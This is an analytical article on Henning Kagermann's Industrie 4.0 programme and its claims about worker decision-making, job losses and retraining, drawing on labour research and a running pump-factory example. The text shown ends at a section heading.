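# Henning Kagermann on human work, skills and the worker's role in smart factories

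## Kagermann, Industrie 4.0 and the socio-technical approach to factory work

Henning Kagermann (born 1947) is a German physicist and former software executive, and one of the founders of Industrie 4.0, the German programme for connecting machines, products and people in manufacturing through the internet. He earned a doctorate in theoretical physics in Braunschweig in 1975 and joined the software company SAP in 1982, where he first worked on cost accounting. He led SAP with its co-founder Hasso Plattner from 1998, and was its sole chief executive for most of the time from 2003 until he retired in May 2009. SAP sells software that large firms use to plan their orders, stocks and spending, so Kagermann came to factory work from planning rather than labour research. In June 2009 he became president of acatech, Germany's National Academy of Science and Engineering, which advises government and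 the public. Chancellor Angela Merkel took his advice on technology and in 2010 appointed him to chair a working group on innovation policy.

The name Industrie 4.0 comes from a conversation in acatech's project office in December 2010. Wolfgang Wahlster, an artificial intelligence researcher, recalls in DFKI's 2024 interview *3 questions to Wolfgang Wahlster* that he came up with it while talking to Kagermann and Wolf-Dieter Lukas, an official at the research ministry. They wanted something catchier than "cyber-physical production systems", the term they had been using. The "4.0" was meant to suggest both software versions and a fourth industrial revolution. The three men published the idea on 1 April 2011. Kagermann and Wahlster (2022) write in *Ten Years of Industrie 4.0* that Merkel used the term two days later in her speech opening the Hannover trade fair. At the time, the three men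 wanted to make the German economy more resilient and competitive after the global financial crisis.

A cyber-physical system is physical equipment with embedded computers that exchange data over a network and act on it. Suppose a factory builds pumps to order. In a conventional plant, the planning office fixes the week's sequence, and a broken milling machine delays every pump behind it. In a smart factory, the machines, products and planning systems are networked and partly control themselves. Each pump has a digital twin, a data record that mirrors it and holds the customer's specification. The milling machines and driverless carts have twins too. When the casing is ready for its next step, the pump's twin finds a suitable free machine, reserves it and requests a cart. If that machine fails, the twin reserves another. Kagermann and Wahlster compare this to a marketplace in which the product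 selects the production services it needs. People still fit the seals, set up the machine for an unusual casing and judge whether a noise on the test bench matters.

### The argument about work in the 2013 report

The same screen at the bench where a worker assembles the pumps can be used in two ways. The software can show her one step at a time, measure how long she takes and withhold the next step until she confirms the last. Or it can show her which orders are waiting, which parts are late and the test bench results, and let her decide the sequence.

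In *Recommendations for implementing the strategic initiative INDUSTRIE 4.0*, Kagermann, Wahlster and Helbig (2013) argue, chiefly in sections 2.4 and 5.5, that the same technology can control every detail of a person's work or supply information for decisions that the worker makes. Whether the jobs are good or bad therefore depends on the scientists and managers who design and run the factory, not on the technology. Kagermann and his co-authors clearly prefer a factory in which workers decide more, and they want training to go with it.

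They call the method the socio-technical approach. It means designing technology, work organisation and training together, because each changes the effects of the others. At the pump bench, for example, letting the assembler choose the sequence achieves little if nobody has taught her to read the order queue, if her supervisor still fixes the order every morning, or if the software rejects any change to the plan. The idea is much older than Industrie 4.0. In *The Challenge of Socio-Technical Work Design* (2026), Hartmut Hirsch-Kreinsen, a sociologist of work in Dortmund, traces it to the British Tavistock researchers of the early 1950s and gives its basic principle as "joint optimisation". Designers should adjust technology, people and organisation to one another, rather than perfect the machinery first and then fit people to whatever remains. They should expect this to bring both better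 work and higher productivity. His account is also relevant to the dispute discussed below.

The 2013 report names three dangers for workers: loss of control, alienation and overwork. Each could arise in the pump factory. If the twins book machines among themselves, the assembler may have to answer for a delivery date without knowing why the plan changed. If she spends her shift watching a model of the pump, she may feel less connected to the pump itself. Greater responsibility, with no change in staffing or deadlines, can mean more work. The socio-technical approach is meant to prevent these outcomes, and the report does not claim that the technology will do so by itself.

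The two editions of the report describe Kagermann's role differently. The English imprint lists him, Wahlster and Johannes Helbig of Deutsche Post under "Authors". The German original, acatech's *Umsetzungsempfehlungen für das Zukunftsprojekt Industrie 4.0* (2013), lists the same three as "Herausgeber" (editors or publishers), followed by a separate editorial team from acatech. The contents came from the larger Industrie 4.0 Working Group, which had subgroups for particular subjects. Wahlster, a specialist in artificial intelligence, led the subgroup on human beings and work, whose members included a trade union representative. The passages on work are therefore best read as a collective position that Kagermann signed and promoted, and no single sentence in them can safely be taken as his personal view.

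The report endorses "better, not cheaper", a strategy whose name was the slogan German unions had used for some years to answer threats of wage cuts and relocation. It holds that a firm under price pressure should improve its products, its processes and the skills of its staff rather than cut pay or jobs. The endorsement was a concession from a group made up largely of company representatives and engineers, because it tied the new technology to a particular way of competing. A networked pump factory could just as well serve the opposite strategy, with lower-paid workers following stricter instructions.

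Co-determination gives such a commitment some force in Germany. It is the legal right of employees to take part in certain company decisions through elected works councils and seats on company boards. Managers who want to install the screen at the assembly bench have to deal with a works council that asks what the screen records and who may look at it. Hirsch-Kreinsen points out that works councils in German-speaking countries have more extensive rights over the design of jobs and work processes than those in many other countries. The 2013 argument therefore relies on an institution that other countries do not gain by adopting the software.

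### The charge that technology came first

Several German labour researchers were unconvinced. They all object that Industrie 4.0 started from what machines could do and treated work as something to sort out afterwards, but their arguments differ, and some are stronger than others.

In *Industrie 4.0 und Qualifikation*, Peter Brödner (2015), a researcher on computing in organisations at the University of Siegen, calls Industrie 4.0 the third wave of technological exuberance since the late 1940s. Long periods of disillusionment followed the first two. The 2013 report divides industrial history into four stages: steam and mechanisation, electrically driven mass production, computer-supported automation, and now cyber-physical systems. Brödner objects that this leaves out changes at least as important, such as the division of labour into specialised operations and the separation of planning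 from execution. Explaining history through machines alone, he argues, leads to technological determinism, the long-refuted belief that technology develops by a logic of its own and society adapts. Supposedly inevitable progress often serves somebody's interest, such as an owner's wish to depend less on workers who think for themselves.

This is a fair criticism of the four stages but not of the report's view of work, because sections 2.4 and 5.5 reject determinism outright and hold that people choose how the technology shapes jobs. Brödner concludes almost the same thing, that nobody can derive future skill needs from digital technology because they depend on the strategy a company picks. His version of "better, not cheaper" contrasts "low-road" firms, which cut wages, staff and costs, with "high-road" firms, which develop their workers' abilities and use those abilities to win new business.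 He cites studies in which high-road firms are 25 to 50 percent more productive, though such comparisons cannot by themselves show that good work caused the difference, since productive firms can also better afford it. He also grants that some concepts of Industrie 4.0 expressly provide for human participation. The report thus contains a determinist history and an anti-determinist chapter on work, and never reconciles the two.

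Brödner has a more practical worry about multi-agent systems, in which many programs, like the twins in the pump factory, negotiate with one another. Such a system's behavior depends on everything that has happened to it before, so it may react differently in situations that look alike to the worker, who is under pressure to deliver and cannot predict her own tools. Her skill also fades while the system runs smoothly, although the factory needs it when the system breaks down. This explains how the "loss of control" that the 2013 text only mentions could come about. Brödner also expected little from artificial intelligence as a replacement for human ability. That forecast has held up poorly; in the 2024 interview, Wahlster could already point to collaborative robots that generate part of their own program code. The worry about unpredictable tools does not depend on the forecast, and more capable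 systems may well make it more pressing.

Hausstein, in *Gesellschaftswissenschaftliche Perspektiven auf Industrie 4.0*, reports the sociologist Sabine Pfeiffer's view that engineers and computer scientists drove the vision together with powerful, economically motivated actors, who constructed a picture of the future in order to shape the present. Her criticism differs from Brödner's historical one because it treats technology less as the cause than as the name under which these actors pursued their interests. The founders' own recollections partly support her. Kagermann and Wahlster write that merging real and virtual spaces was technologically interesting but would have made an impact only "in specialist circles" without the new name, and they are openly proud that Industrie 4.0 became an "export hit". This doesn't make the programme insincere about work, but it does mean that industrial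 competitiveness was the initial purpose and that job quality had to be pursued within it.

Ralf Kopp, of the social research centre in Dortmund, studies social innovation, meaning new social practices as distinct from new devices. In *Industrie 4.0 und soziale Innovation* (2016), he acknowledges that official statements on Industrie 4.0 routinely support socio-technical design and participation. He objects that this support remains verbal, because people invoke social innovation without any theory of it, and that the focus on production narrows a debate that ought to cover services and social problems as well. "Arbeiten 4.0", the German debate about the future of work, became established only from early 2015, and its version number shows that it was a reaction to Industrie 4.0. Kopp does not reject Industrie 4.0. His study draws on a reading of the literature and six expert interviews, at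 a time when empirical research had barely begun, so it can identify gaps in the debate but can show little about what was happening in factories.

His sharpest criticism is that the socio-technical approach is good at identifying the factors that matter but weak at deriving a procedure for the participation it calls for. The pump factory has the same problem. Everyone there may agree that assemblers should help design the screen, yet nobody knows at which meeting they would do it, what information they would have, or what happens if they say no.

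### The founders' reply

Kagermann and Wahlster gave their own account in 2022. Only the two of them signed it, so it comes closer to Kagermann's personal view than the 2013 report does. They write that putting people at the centre is a "basic prerequisite and success factor". They say Industrie 4.0 does not lead to factories without people, and that assistance systems, such as collaborative robots and software agents, support workers in complex tasks and help to include older and disabled people. They also say that trade unions "were closely involved in the entire process and contributed constructively".

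"The entire process" is an overstatement. According to its founders, a computer scientist, a former software executive and a ministry official invented the programme between December 2010 and April 2011, and the unions were among those who then recognised its importance. acatech's *Industrie 4.0* records that three industry associations (BITKOM, VDMA and ZVEI) founded the Plattform Industrie 4.0 to coordinate the next steps the day after the working group handed its report to Merkel in April 2013. No union was among the platform's founders. But the labour researcher Hirsch-Kreinsen supports the claim for the programme's development after its invention. He describes a cooperation of politics, business, academia, associations and "above all" the metalworkers' union, and credits it with making work design a topic from the outset, despite the strong slant towards engineering. He concludes that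 nobody can call Industrie 4.0 predominantly technology-centred. He is not disinterested, since he belongs to the Industrie 4.0 research advisory board that acatech coordinates, according to Valve World Expo's *Technical and social dimensions of Industry 4.0 are underestimated*. But he was also the board member responsible for the series in which Kopp's critique appeared, and his 2026 essay is critical of the programme.

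Critics can find some support in the 2022 article. After the short section on people, Kagermann and Wahlster name six trends for the next decade: industrial AI, edge computing (processing data close to the machines), 5G networks, team robotics, autonomous transport inside the factory and trustworthy data infrastructures. Only team robotics involves workers. In the plan for "zero-defect" production, AI systems monitor video streams and wearable sensors to detect a wrong action by a worker or a robot as it occurs, and the worker then receives an explanation and a checklist. Such a system could assist workers well, but it could also let foremen monitor them more closely than ever before, and the 2013 authors had themselves said that the difference lies in the design. In the passage on error detection, Kagermann and Wahlster do not discuss who else may see the recordings or what part the works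 council plays.

### Industry 5.0 and the order of priorities

The European Commission made this criticism official in 2021 when it presented "Industry 5.0", a concept that asks industry to be human-centred, sustainable and resilient. It was meant to complement Industrie 4.0, which supporters of the new concept considered too technical and too economic. Hirsch-Kreinsen describes human-centred work as the independent variable in Industry 5.0, meaning that technology has to follow from it. In Industrie 4.0, by contrast, work is a "loosely coupled dependent variable of digitisation", meaning that the technology comes first and the organisation of work follows with some room for choice. At the pump factory, planners following Industry 5.0 would ask what a good assembly job looks like and then buy equipment to suit it, while planners following Industrie 4.0 would start with the networked line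 and look for the best jobs it allows.

The Research Council Industrie 4.0, an expert body that acatech coordinates, and the Plattform Industrie 4.0 rejected the new term in a joint statement. Wahlster, a member of the council, defended the decision in the interview. He argued that the meaning of Industrie 4.0 has always expanded and now includes digital twins and production planning by generative AI, which nobody had in mind in 2010. In his view, it makes no sense to proclaim another revolution over a few extensions, less than thirty years after the last one and while the original goals remain partly unmet.

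This is sound as an argument about labels, and the 2013 text supports it to the extent that the programme included human-centred work eight years before Brussels asked for it. But it does not address priorities, since a term can include good work and still rank it second. Wahlster also lists how a team of robots and people could share its tasks fairly among the problems that still need research. He treats that as work for the next decade, although Industrie 4.0 was already thirteen years old. Industry 5.0 has the priorities the critics wanted but has achieved little. Hirsch-Kreinsen finds its goals broad and unspecific, and sees very limited involvement by companies.

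Industrie 4.0 therefore did address work, but as a secondary concern. Hirsch-Kreinsen raises a harder objection to the socio-technical approach in both programmes. He calls the approach "voluntaristic", meaning that it assumes people can have good work simply by deciding to have it. The 2013 report says that scientists and managers determine the quality of work, but managers do not choose freely. According to the research Hirsch-Kreinsen draws on, human-centred design pays off in the long run but brings short-term costs and risks that are difficult to quantify. Many firms, especially small ones, therefore install the technology and rely on their employees to adapt informally.

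The report's safeguard against that was a strong union with its own strategy, and this is the part that has weakened most. Hirsch-Kreinsen writes that many works councils now see digital technology merely as a way of cutting jobs and often resist it. The unions have turned from work design to defending plants and jobs, which one union representative explained to him by saying that "because of the economic crisis, the hut is burning".

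## The worker as decision-maker in the smart factory

In their 2013 report, Kagermann and colleagues write that smart factories need "employees who are empowered to act as decision-makers and controllers". Like the report's other passages on work, this is a collective position that Kagermann signed. The statement is ambiguous, and different evidence would count against it depending on how it is read.

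As a prediction, the sentence means that people in networked factories will make decisions, which a survey of such factories could disprove. As a requirement of production, it means that a smart factory runs badly unless workers make decisions. One plant that ran well for years on strict instructions would be evidence against this. As a norm, it means that workers should decide because their work is better that way. A survey could not refute this norm, but it might show that following it is expensive.

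The wording fits the requirement best, since it concerns what factories need. But according to the same report, managers can use the technology either to control workers closely or to inform workers' decisions. If managers have that choice, close control must work at least well enough for them to consider it, so production does not strictly require workers who decide. A firm still needs such workers if it wants to compete on quality and variety, as "better, not cheaper" recommends. Managers who have chosen to compete on price have no reason to accept this weaker requirement.

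### From complexity to discretion

The argument for the requirement has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Smart factories are complex and change often.
2. Complex, changing production needs human judgement.
3. People can exercise judgement only if they have the skill to form it and the freedom to act on it.
4. Firms should therefore organise work so that workers have both.

The factories that Kagermann and Wahlster have in mind can fairly be called complex, because they make customised products in small batches and change over quickly. Ordinary factories are often simpler. Hirsch-Kreinsen (2023), in *Industry 4.0*, draws on about 23 case studies of German companies, most of them small or medium-sized, from research projects at Dortmund between 2014 and 2019. Some of the digital systems in those companies were still pilots or stood alone. A complex system can also contain very simple jobs,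 such as packing boxes in a warehouse that runs on intricate software.

The step from complexity to human judgement is the weakest, because software sometimes handles complexity better than people do. On the science news service idw, the production research institute Fraunhofer IPK describes processes so complex that average machine operators can no longer find the best settings from experience alone. Assistance systems then take over that judgement by suggesting settings or guiding the operator through the process.

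Whether a worker handles a difficult situation better than software can depend on what makes it difficult. If a process has forty settings and sensors have recorded their effects thousands of times, a learning system has a good chance of outperforming an experienced operator. If a supplier has changed an alloy without notice, or water is dripping onto the test bench, the records may contain nothing similar, and somebody has to work out what is happening. In *Robots, Industry 4.0 and Humans*, Pfeiffer (2016) uses qualitative studies of assembly to argue that even assembly work is more than routine. Her argument supports the premise for unfamiliar problems, but software may still be better at handling those with extensive records.

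*Man or Machine* (2016), published by the consultancy Roland Berger with a contribution from Andreas Neef of the foresight firm Z-Punkt, goes much further. It predicts that experience, judgement and discretion "will hardly add any value at the point of production", because sensors and self-teaching software will absorb them. On this view, machines will replace skilled workers and middle managers, the people the 2013 report aimed to empower.

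Some evidence from outside factories suggests that software can capture workers' experience. *From Automation to Augmentation*, a 2026 review of research on AI and work design, cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues of customer support. Generative AI raised productivity by 14 percent on average and by 34 percent among novices, because it passed on what experienced colleagues knew. Experienced workers are still the source of that knowledge, but their advantage over beginners shrinks.

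The forecast nevertheless leaves a good deal of judgement to people. "Configurators" would recognise errors and adjust the system to local conditions, and "continuity engineers" would improvise when something fails, so both would exercise judgement at or very near the point of production. The forecast is therefore more plausible as a claim that fewer people will exercise judgement than as a claim that judgement will lose its value. It also does not explain where continuity engineers would learn to improvise once the skilled jobs that teach improvisation have gone.

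The premise that judgement needs both skill and freedom holds up better: the pump assembler has to be able to read the order queue and be allowed to change it. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) expresses a similar idea in an economic model:

φ(D, W) = φ₀(D) × g(W, H)

Here φ is the factor by which AI raises the productivity of workers whose skills it can augment. D is the amount of AI, W the design of the workplace, including who may make decisions, and H the level of those skills. The model assumes, but does not show, that W and H reinforce each other, so that better design raises φ more where workers are more skilled, and training raises φ more where the design lets workers use their skills. The 2013 argument depends on this assumption, which the model makes explicit.

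In the same model, the conclusion doesn't hold for every factory. If skills that AI can augment make up too small a share of the workforce's cognitive skills, a design centred on automation is the most profitable. The firm can then either train its workers until the other design is more profitable, or leave their skills as they are and give the decisions to someone else.

Hirsch-Kreinsen found the second arrangement, the polarised organisation, in his case studies. A few highly skilled people run the systems, others carry out simple tasks, and the medium-skilled jobs between them decline. He saw this most clearly in networked logistics, where companies had created more complex jobs for managers and supervisors but kept simple packing and assembly work because labour was cheaper than automation. Such a plant satisfies the first three steps of the argument. It is complex, it relies on human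 judgement, and the people who exercise that judgement, who do not include the packers, have skill and freedom.

Hirsch-Kreinsen calls the alternative upgrading, in which skill requirements rise for nearly everyone and skilled machine operators use better information to decide the sequence of work themselves. The 2013 report expressed hope for this kind of factory. Hirsch-Kreinsen sees good reasons for optimism about it, but his evidence for it is weaker than his evidence for polarisation because it includes managers' predictions. His group also spoke mainly to managers and works councils, who may not know how much an operator decides on a night shift.

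The need for judgement somewhere in the factory is therefore not enough to justify giving discretion to workers in general. There must be another reason, such as the quality of their working lives or the need to keep enough people in practice for when the system fails.

### The claim as machines began to learn

In 2013 the machines in question mostly followed rules and negotiated with one another. acatech's *Innovationspotenziale der Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion* (2016), a study of the innovation potential of human-machine interaction, dealt with machines that learn and adapt to their users. Kagermann directed the study, signed the foreword and was one of the 87 experts interviewed for it. acatech staff wrote the text, and the academy's executive board approved it. The foreword, in which he writes that machines' benefit to people and society must be at the centre, is his own statement, while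 the more detailed claims about factory work are acatech's.

The study describes an imagined worker, Marta, who assembles refrigerators and washing machines with two robots. It states that the scene explores possibilities and is not a forecast. Marta teaches the robots a movement by guiding them by hand, then refines it in an app. If a robot can't tell which screw she wants, it asks her and adds which one the drawing specifies. When a part jams, she finds a solution. Management and the works council had agreed on human-centred automation before the robots came.

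Marta clearly controls her robots, but it is less clear how much she decides about production. When she arrives at half past seven, a refrigerator is first on the plan, and the drawers with the right tools open automatically. The company's IT system gives her information to plan her work efficiently, but the scene doesn't show whether she could build the washing machine first.

The study also sets out a vision in which machines support people but cannot replace them, and skilled production workers "orchestrate" the processes. Users would always know what state a machine is in and what it will do next, and they could switch it off whenever that is safe. These conditions are demanding, and they are harder to meet when machines learn from data, because their behaviour may change from one day to the next. Brödner had raised the same difficulty about programs that negotiate with one another.

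A second difficulty comes from the promise that people will need little or no prior knowledge to operate the machines. This would help many workers, including those with few qualifications, whom the study proposes to employ and train using assistance systems. But operators who need no knowledge of the process have less reason to learn about it, and Marta is valuable because she knows exactly how her robots work and where they are likely to go wrong.

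Kagermann and Nonaka (2019), in *Revitalizing Human-Machine Interaction for the Advancement of Society*, start from ageing workforces and machinery in Germany and Japan. With Youichi Nonaka as the only co-author, the paper is closer to a personal statement by Kagermann than the 2016 study. They observe that digital technologies now perform mainly routine cognitive tasks that people used to do. In the human-centred factory they propose, people concentrate on improving their skills throughout life and creating high-value work. Their summary of the proposal does not mention decisions. High-value work may well involve them, but the term fits a design engineer's job as well as an assembler's.

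In a 2022 article, Kagermann and Wahlster promise teams of workers and robots in which "skilled human personnel" take the lead, but other passages are in tension with this claim. They write that human data analysts "will soon reach their limits" because a networked factory produces so much data, and they want AI to interpret the data automatically. The new generation of factories is to have "modular long-term autonomy".

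On a sympathetic reading, these statements are compatible, because analysts who read sensor curves and assemblers who work beside robots do different jobs, and software that reads the curves may leave the assemblers more time for judgement. But Kagermann and Wahlster want AI to cover the whole cycle "from perceiving over understanding to acting", and a system that also acts takes over some of the decisions. In their account of production planning, digital twins become active agents in a network that coordinates the skills of workers and machines in real time, so a product's twin can request a worker's skill much as it requests a milling machine.

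They do leave people a role as teachers, since industrial AI is to learn from human experts in conversation as well as from data. This is skilled work, and for some workers it may be the most interesting part of the job. But it also gives the system the knowledge that made the worker necessary, so how long the role lasts depends on how often something new comes up in production. The two-sentence passage on robot teams doesn't explain what leading a team involves, or whose decision stands when the worker and the system disagree. Plattform Lernende Systeme, the AI expert network based at acatech, had already published criteria for such cooperation in *Criteria for Human-Machine Interaction with AI* (2020).

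### An illustration: the rejected casing

Suppose a camera system in the pump factory inspects casings before assembly. In this invented example, it rejects four casings per shift, and one rejection in twenty is wrong. The assembler can press one button to confirm a rejection, which sends the casing to scrap, or another to override it and use the casing. She would decide nothing if the factory removed both buttons and let her watch a cart take the casing away, but having the buttons doesn't necessarily mean she is deciding.

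If the cart leaves after fifteen seconds, the worker has no time to measure anything, so she confirms. With three minutes she could examine the casing, but she would need more information than a red light gives. A picture of the scratch, with its depth and the permitted depth, might let her see that it lies on a surface that no seal touches. The explanations that Kagermann and Wahlster want workers to receive could provide this information, though the accompanying checklist leaves her less to decide.

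The assembler will also confirm whenever she is in doubt if every override needs a written reason and appears in her supervisor's weekly figures, while a confirmation has no consequences for her. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. The button gives her formal authority, but real authority remains with the system and with whoever set its threshold for rejecting a casing. *From Automation to Augmentation* applies this distinction to AI at work, though it oddly associates the AI's superior information with formal authority, since information can give control over a decision without giving anyone the right to make it.

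The assembler also gets very little practice at recognising a good casing that looks bad, because at four rejections a shift she meets a wrong one only about once in five shifts. Her skill therefore fades, as Brödner warned. If she confirms every rejection, she will be right 95 percent of the time, and her record will not show whether she ever looked. If she spends three minutes on each, she works for an hour to save one casing, which makes sense for an expensive casing but not for a cheap seal. She also gets no prompt to check defective casings that the camera accepts, and those errors may be more dangerous.

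If managers wanted her to keep deciding, they could have her inspect a random sample of casings each shift before she sees the camera's result. She would stay in practice, and they would learn how good the camera is. This takes time, and a manager might reasonably ask why the firm should pay for it if the camera is usually right. *From Automation to Augmentation* cites a model by Athey and colleagues that suggests one answer. In the model, a firm that wants effort from its workers may refuse to delegate decisions to AI even where the AI performs better, because people who no longer decide have less reason to develop their judgement.

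In acatech's *3 questions for Angelika Bullinger-Hoffmann about Artificial Intelligence and industrial work* (2024), Bullinger-Hoffmann, a professor of ergonomics in Chemnitz, describes an AI that offers a work planner several feasible options and evaluates them in real time. The planner then uses experience to choose the best. If a milling machine fails in the pump factory, the planner might receive three new schedules. She has a real choice, but the software has drawn up and scored the options. Her experience counts for most if she may reject all three, perhaps because she knows the customer would happily take half the pumps now and the rest next week.

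Bullinger-Hoffmann also stresses that workers accept AI more readily if they feel free to act, and find it restrictive if they feel patronised. This is a good reason to involve them early. However, it is easier to give workers a sense of freedom than to give them authority. An override button may provide that sense for a while, even if nobody dares to press it.

*From Automation to Augmentation* proposes more concrete checks. Can frontline workers act on the AI's recommendation themselves, or does it go to a supervisor? Is there a procedure for when a worker disagrees with the system? Do workers have a say in which tasks the AI takes on? A works council could put these questions to management before the camera arrives. It would have to ask them again later because, as Hirsch-Kreinsen points out in his 2026 essay, tasks keep shifting between people and AI systems as the situation changes.

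### Evidence on discretion

Researchers have studied workers' wellbeing under AI much more than their authority to make decisions. Of the 120 papers covered in *From Automation to Augmentation*, 76 address wellbeing. The review includes only nine direct pieces of evidence on decision authority and only four papers on how to divide tasks between people and AI within a workflow. As of April 2026, the 2013 report's central claim about work therefore concerned one of the least studied parts of the subject, and there was little field evidence from factories to confirm or reject it.

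Some of the best measurements come from offices. The review cites a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues of consultants using GPT-4. The consultants completed 12.2 percent more tasks, with 40 percent higher quality, when the tasks were within the model's abilities, but their performance fell by 19 percentage points on tasks outside them. These figures are weak evidence about a factory today, because newer models can do far more than GPT-4 and consultants are not assemblers. But the result is a warning about the casing, because it shows that people who are free to overrule a system do not reliably notice when they should.

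Hirsch-Kreinsen writes in his essay that, according to his group's research, low-skilled employees in logistics often prefer restrictive, predictable routines because they find them less stressful, and that employees have on various occasions rejected experiments with group work. This is a problem for anyone who wants workers to make more decisions, though he gives no figures. The preference may be sensible, given the danger of overwork described in the 2013 report itself. A fair test would offer workers the decisions together with the time, training and pay to go with them, and then count how many still refused. Hirsch-Kreinsen does not say whether the rejected experiments offered all of these.

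## Job losses, skills and retraining

In their 2013 report, Kagermann and colleagues expected the number of simple manual tasks to fall. They saw this as a threat to semi-skilled workers and called such an outcome unacceptable, but they did not estimate how many people might lose their jobs.

In his own statements, Kagermann links the threat to jobs to Germany falling behind. In the interview *We are the first country to have a vision of the future* (2014), he said that "millions of jobs" depend on Germany managing the move to Industrie 4.0 well enough to keep its strong position. Two years later, in a column for Hitachi, he worried that small and medium-sized firms, which are very important for employment, were hesitating while large companies invested.

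In their 2022 article, Kagermann and Wahlster count on new jobs from "nearshoring", or moving production closer to home. Yet in a later passage they want companies to replace "manual or cognitive routine tasks by autonomous systems". This is compatible with their assurance that factories will not be empty of people, but only because that assurance is so weak that it would still hold if a factory lost a third of its workers.

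These statements and the acatech papers he signed or introduced contain four separate arguments against the fear of job losses: competitiveness saves jobs, an ageing population leaves vacancies, assistance systems keep older and disabled people in work, and retraining moves people to new tasks. Each depends on different conditions, and some of them conflict.

### Competitiveness and the forecast of new jobs

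Suppose a hundred people in the pump factory assemble a hundred pumps a day. After the company networks the line, eighty people can do the same work. If the factory now sells 125 pumps a day, all hundred people keep their jobs. If it sells 110, it needs only 88 people, even though sales have risen. If it never modernises and a foreign rival undercuts it, all hundred may lose their jobs, which is the case Kagermann had in mind in 2014. So competitiveness saves every job only if sales grow at least as fast as output per worker. For Germany as a whole, orders that one German pump maker takes from another don't count towards that growth.

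In 2015, the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) worked with 20 industry experts to estimate how ten uses of the technology, such as robot-assisted production and predictive maintenance, would affect 40 groups of jobs in 23 German manufacturing industries by 2025. The scenario BCG thought most likely assumes that half of the possible adoption takes place and that the technology adds 1 percent a year to growth. About 610,000 jobs in assembly and production would disappear and about 960,000 new ones would appear, for a net gain of 350,000 jobs, or 5 percent of a workforce of roughly seven million.

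Most of this gain comes from the assumption about growth. Only about 210,000 of the new jobs are for specialists in IT, data analysis and research, while about 760,000 result from higher revenue (BCG rounds its figures, so they don't add up exactly). Without the extra revenue, the forecast becomes a net loss of around 400,000 jobs. If the new jobs rise in proportion to growth, Industrie 4.0 has to add slightly more than half a percent of growth a year before it creates more jobs than it eliminates.

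BCG also expected nearshoring to help employment, because low wages abroad matter less when production needs more capital and less labour. But plants that can return because they need few workers will bring few jobs with them.

German manufacturing has shrunk since then. The Federal Statistical Office counted about 5.43 million people in manufacturing establishments with at least 50 employees at the end of September 2025, roughly 120,000 fewer than a year earlier. This doesn't refute the forecast, because BCG estimated only the additional effect of Industrie 4.0 and said explicitly that it was not predicting overall employment. The forecast could still be right if even more jobs would have been lost without the technology, but it is very hard to test because nobody can observe what would have happened in that case.

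Changes in output give some indication of why jobs were lost. When machines replace workers, employment falls while output holds steady or rises. According to BCG, this happened between 1997 and 2013, when automation and offshoring reduced the German manufacturing workforce by 18 percent although production grew. In recent years, output has fallen along with employment, which suggests that weak demand, expensive energy and foreign competition have caused more of the job losses than automation. Automation may still have contributed, because a company short of orders has a strong motive to save labour and may not rehire when orders return.

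Automation does not explain the recent job losses well, despite fears that smart factories would put masses of people out of work. But the growth that was supposed to create new jobs has not arrived either, and BCG expected robots and AI to replace labour faster after 2025.

### Retirement and assistance systems

According to the demographic argument, jobs will disappear but few people will be dismissed, because so many are about to retire.

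Human resources directors disagreed about this in acatech's *Die digitale Transformation gestalten* (2016), a collection of opinions from a working group. Kagermann had founded the group two years earlier with the businessman Joh. Christian Jacobs and Thomas Sattelberger, who moderated it. In their foreword, the three say they deliberately added no comments to the members' opinions, so none of these can count as Kagermann's view. One member saw a "historic chance" to take human labour out of the factory with hardly any job losses, because the baby boomers were retiring. Another, speaking of services, expected to need 35 to 50 percent fewer people for the same output and doubted that demography alone would cushion the losses. A further remark was that companies would not be able to take all their employees along and that older ones were particularly at risk.

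Retirement can absorb more job losses if they happen slowly. If people work for forty years and the pump factory employs equal numbers of every age, two or three of its hundred workers retire each year. Retirement then absorbs the loss of twenty jobs in about eight years, but only five if the company installs the new line in two years. A factory with many workers in their sixties can absorb more losses, but the vacancies also have to suit the people who need them. When an electrician retires, an assembler cannot take over the job without a lot of training. Even if nobody is dismissed, young people who would have started at the factory will have to look for work elsewhere.

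Bernd Fitzenberger, who directs the Institute for Employment Research (IAB), made a more careful version of the argument at a debate the working group held in November 2023. According to acatech's *Digital transformation of work* (2023), he said that technology can help to maintain productivity when many employees retire. He added that automation at first affected routine tasks but now extends to more complex ones. A worker who spends two years retraining for a more complex job may therefore find that software can already do it.

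Assistance systems are supposed to keep older and disabled people in work. BCG describes a robot that lifts the roof lining into a car, so that the worker only has to align it. A sixty-year-old with a bad back could do this job for several more years. But the robot protects her only if the company buys it to keep her, rather than as a step towards replacing her.

In 2016, reducing physical strain seems to have been a low priority for companies. In a representative survey that acatech commissioned, large firms saw only a small advantage in it, and small and medium-sized firms saw none. Large firms in particular hoped to cut labour costs. A shortage of workers may have changed companies' priorities since, and a device can reduce strain even if the company bought it for another reason.

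Keeping older workers in their jobs longer would also weaken the demographic argument. It helps companies that are badly short of staff, but in a shrinking industry it leaves fewer openings for people whose jobs have disappeared.

### The training proposals of 2013

Retraining has to help the people whom growth and retirement don't help. In section 5.6 of their report, Kagermann and colleagues make several proposals that follow from the socio-technical approach.

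The most general approach is learning at work. Managers should organise jobs so that people learn while doing them, not only on occasional courses. The pump assembler might spend part of each week with the technician who maintains the digital twins, and try out a new sequence on the twin before anyone uses it on the line. This is inexpensive and relevant to her job, but it requires slack in the schedule, because she will skip the learning if she has to meet the same daily target.

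Recognizing informal skills would most help the workers whom the report describes as under threat. A worker may have kept a milling machine running for ten years without a certificate to prove it. Her foreman knows what she can do, but if the factory closes, other employers won't. Formal recognition would let her apply for a skilled job, or start a course at the right level instead of at the beginning.

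Kagermann and colleagues also want IT and production specialists to learn together. A driverless cart in the pump factory may stop because of a worn wheel or a lost message, and a mechanic and a programmer who don't understand each other's work will each tend to suspect the other's half of the system.

Their practical example is the Academy Cube, an online platform that offered unemployed graduates courses in IT and engineering and connected them with companies that had vacancies. This was a reasonable response to a shortage of specialists, but it did little for semi-skilled workers, who were not graduates and mostly still had jobs in 2013.

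Retraining can prevent unemployment only if workers are able to learn the new tasks, somebody offers and pays for the training, and there is a job at the end of it. BCG quotes an estimate by Constanze Kurz of the metalworkers' union IG Metall that about 65 percent of employees in Germany could upgrade their skills to meet the new requirements, which leaves out about a third. BCG expected 40,000 new posts for robot coordinators, who oversee robots and deal with their faults, and thought that companies could often retrain machine operators for them. It also expected 120,000 job losses in production. Even if former production workers filled all the new posts, two thirds of those who lost their jobs would need other work.

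### The 2016 skills study and the double divide

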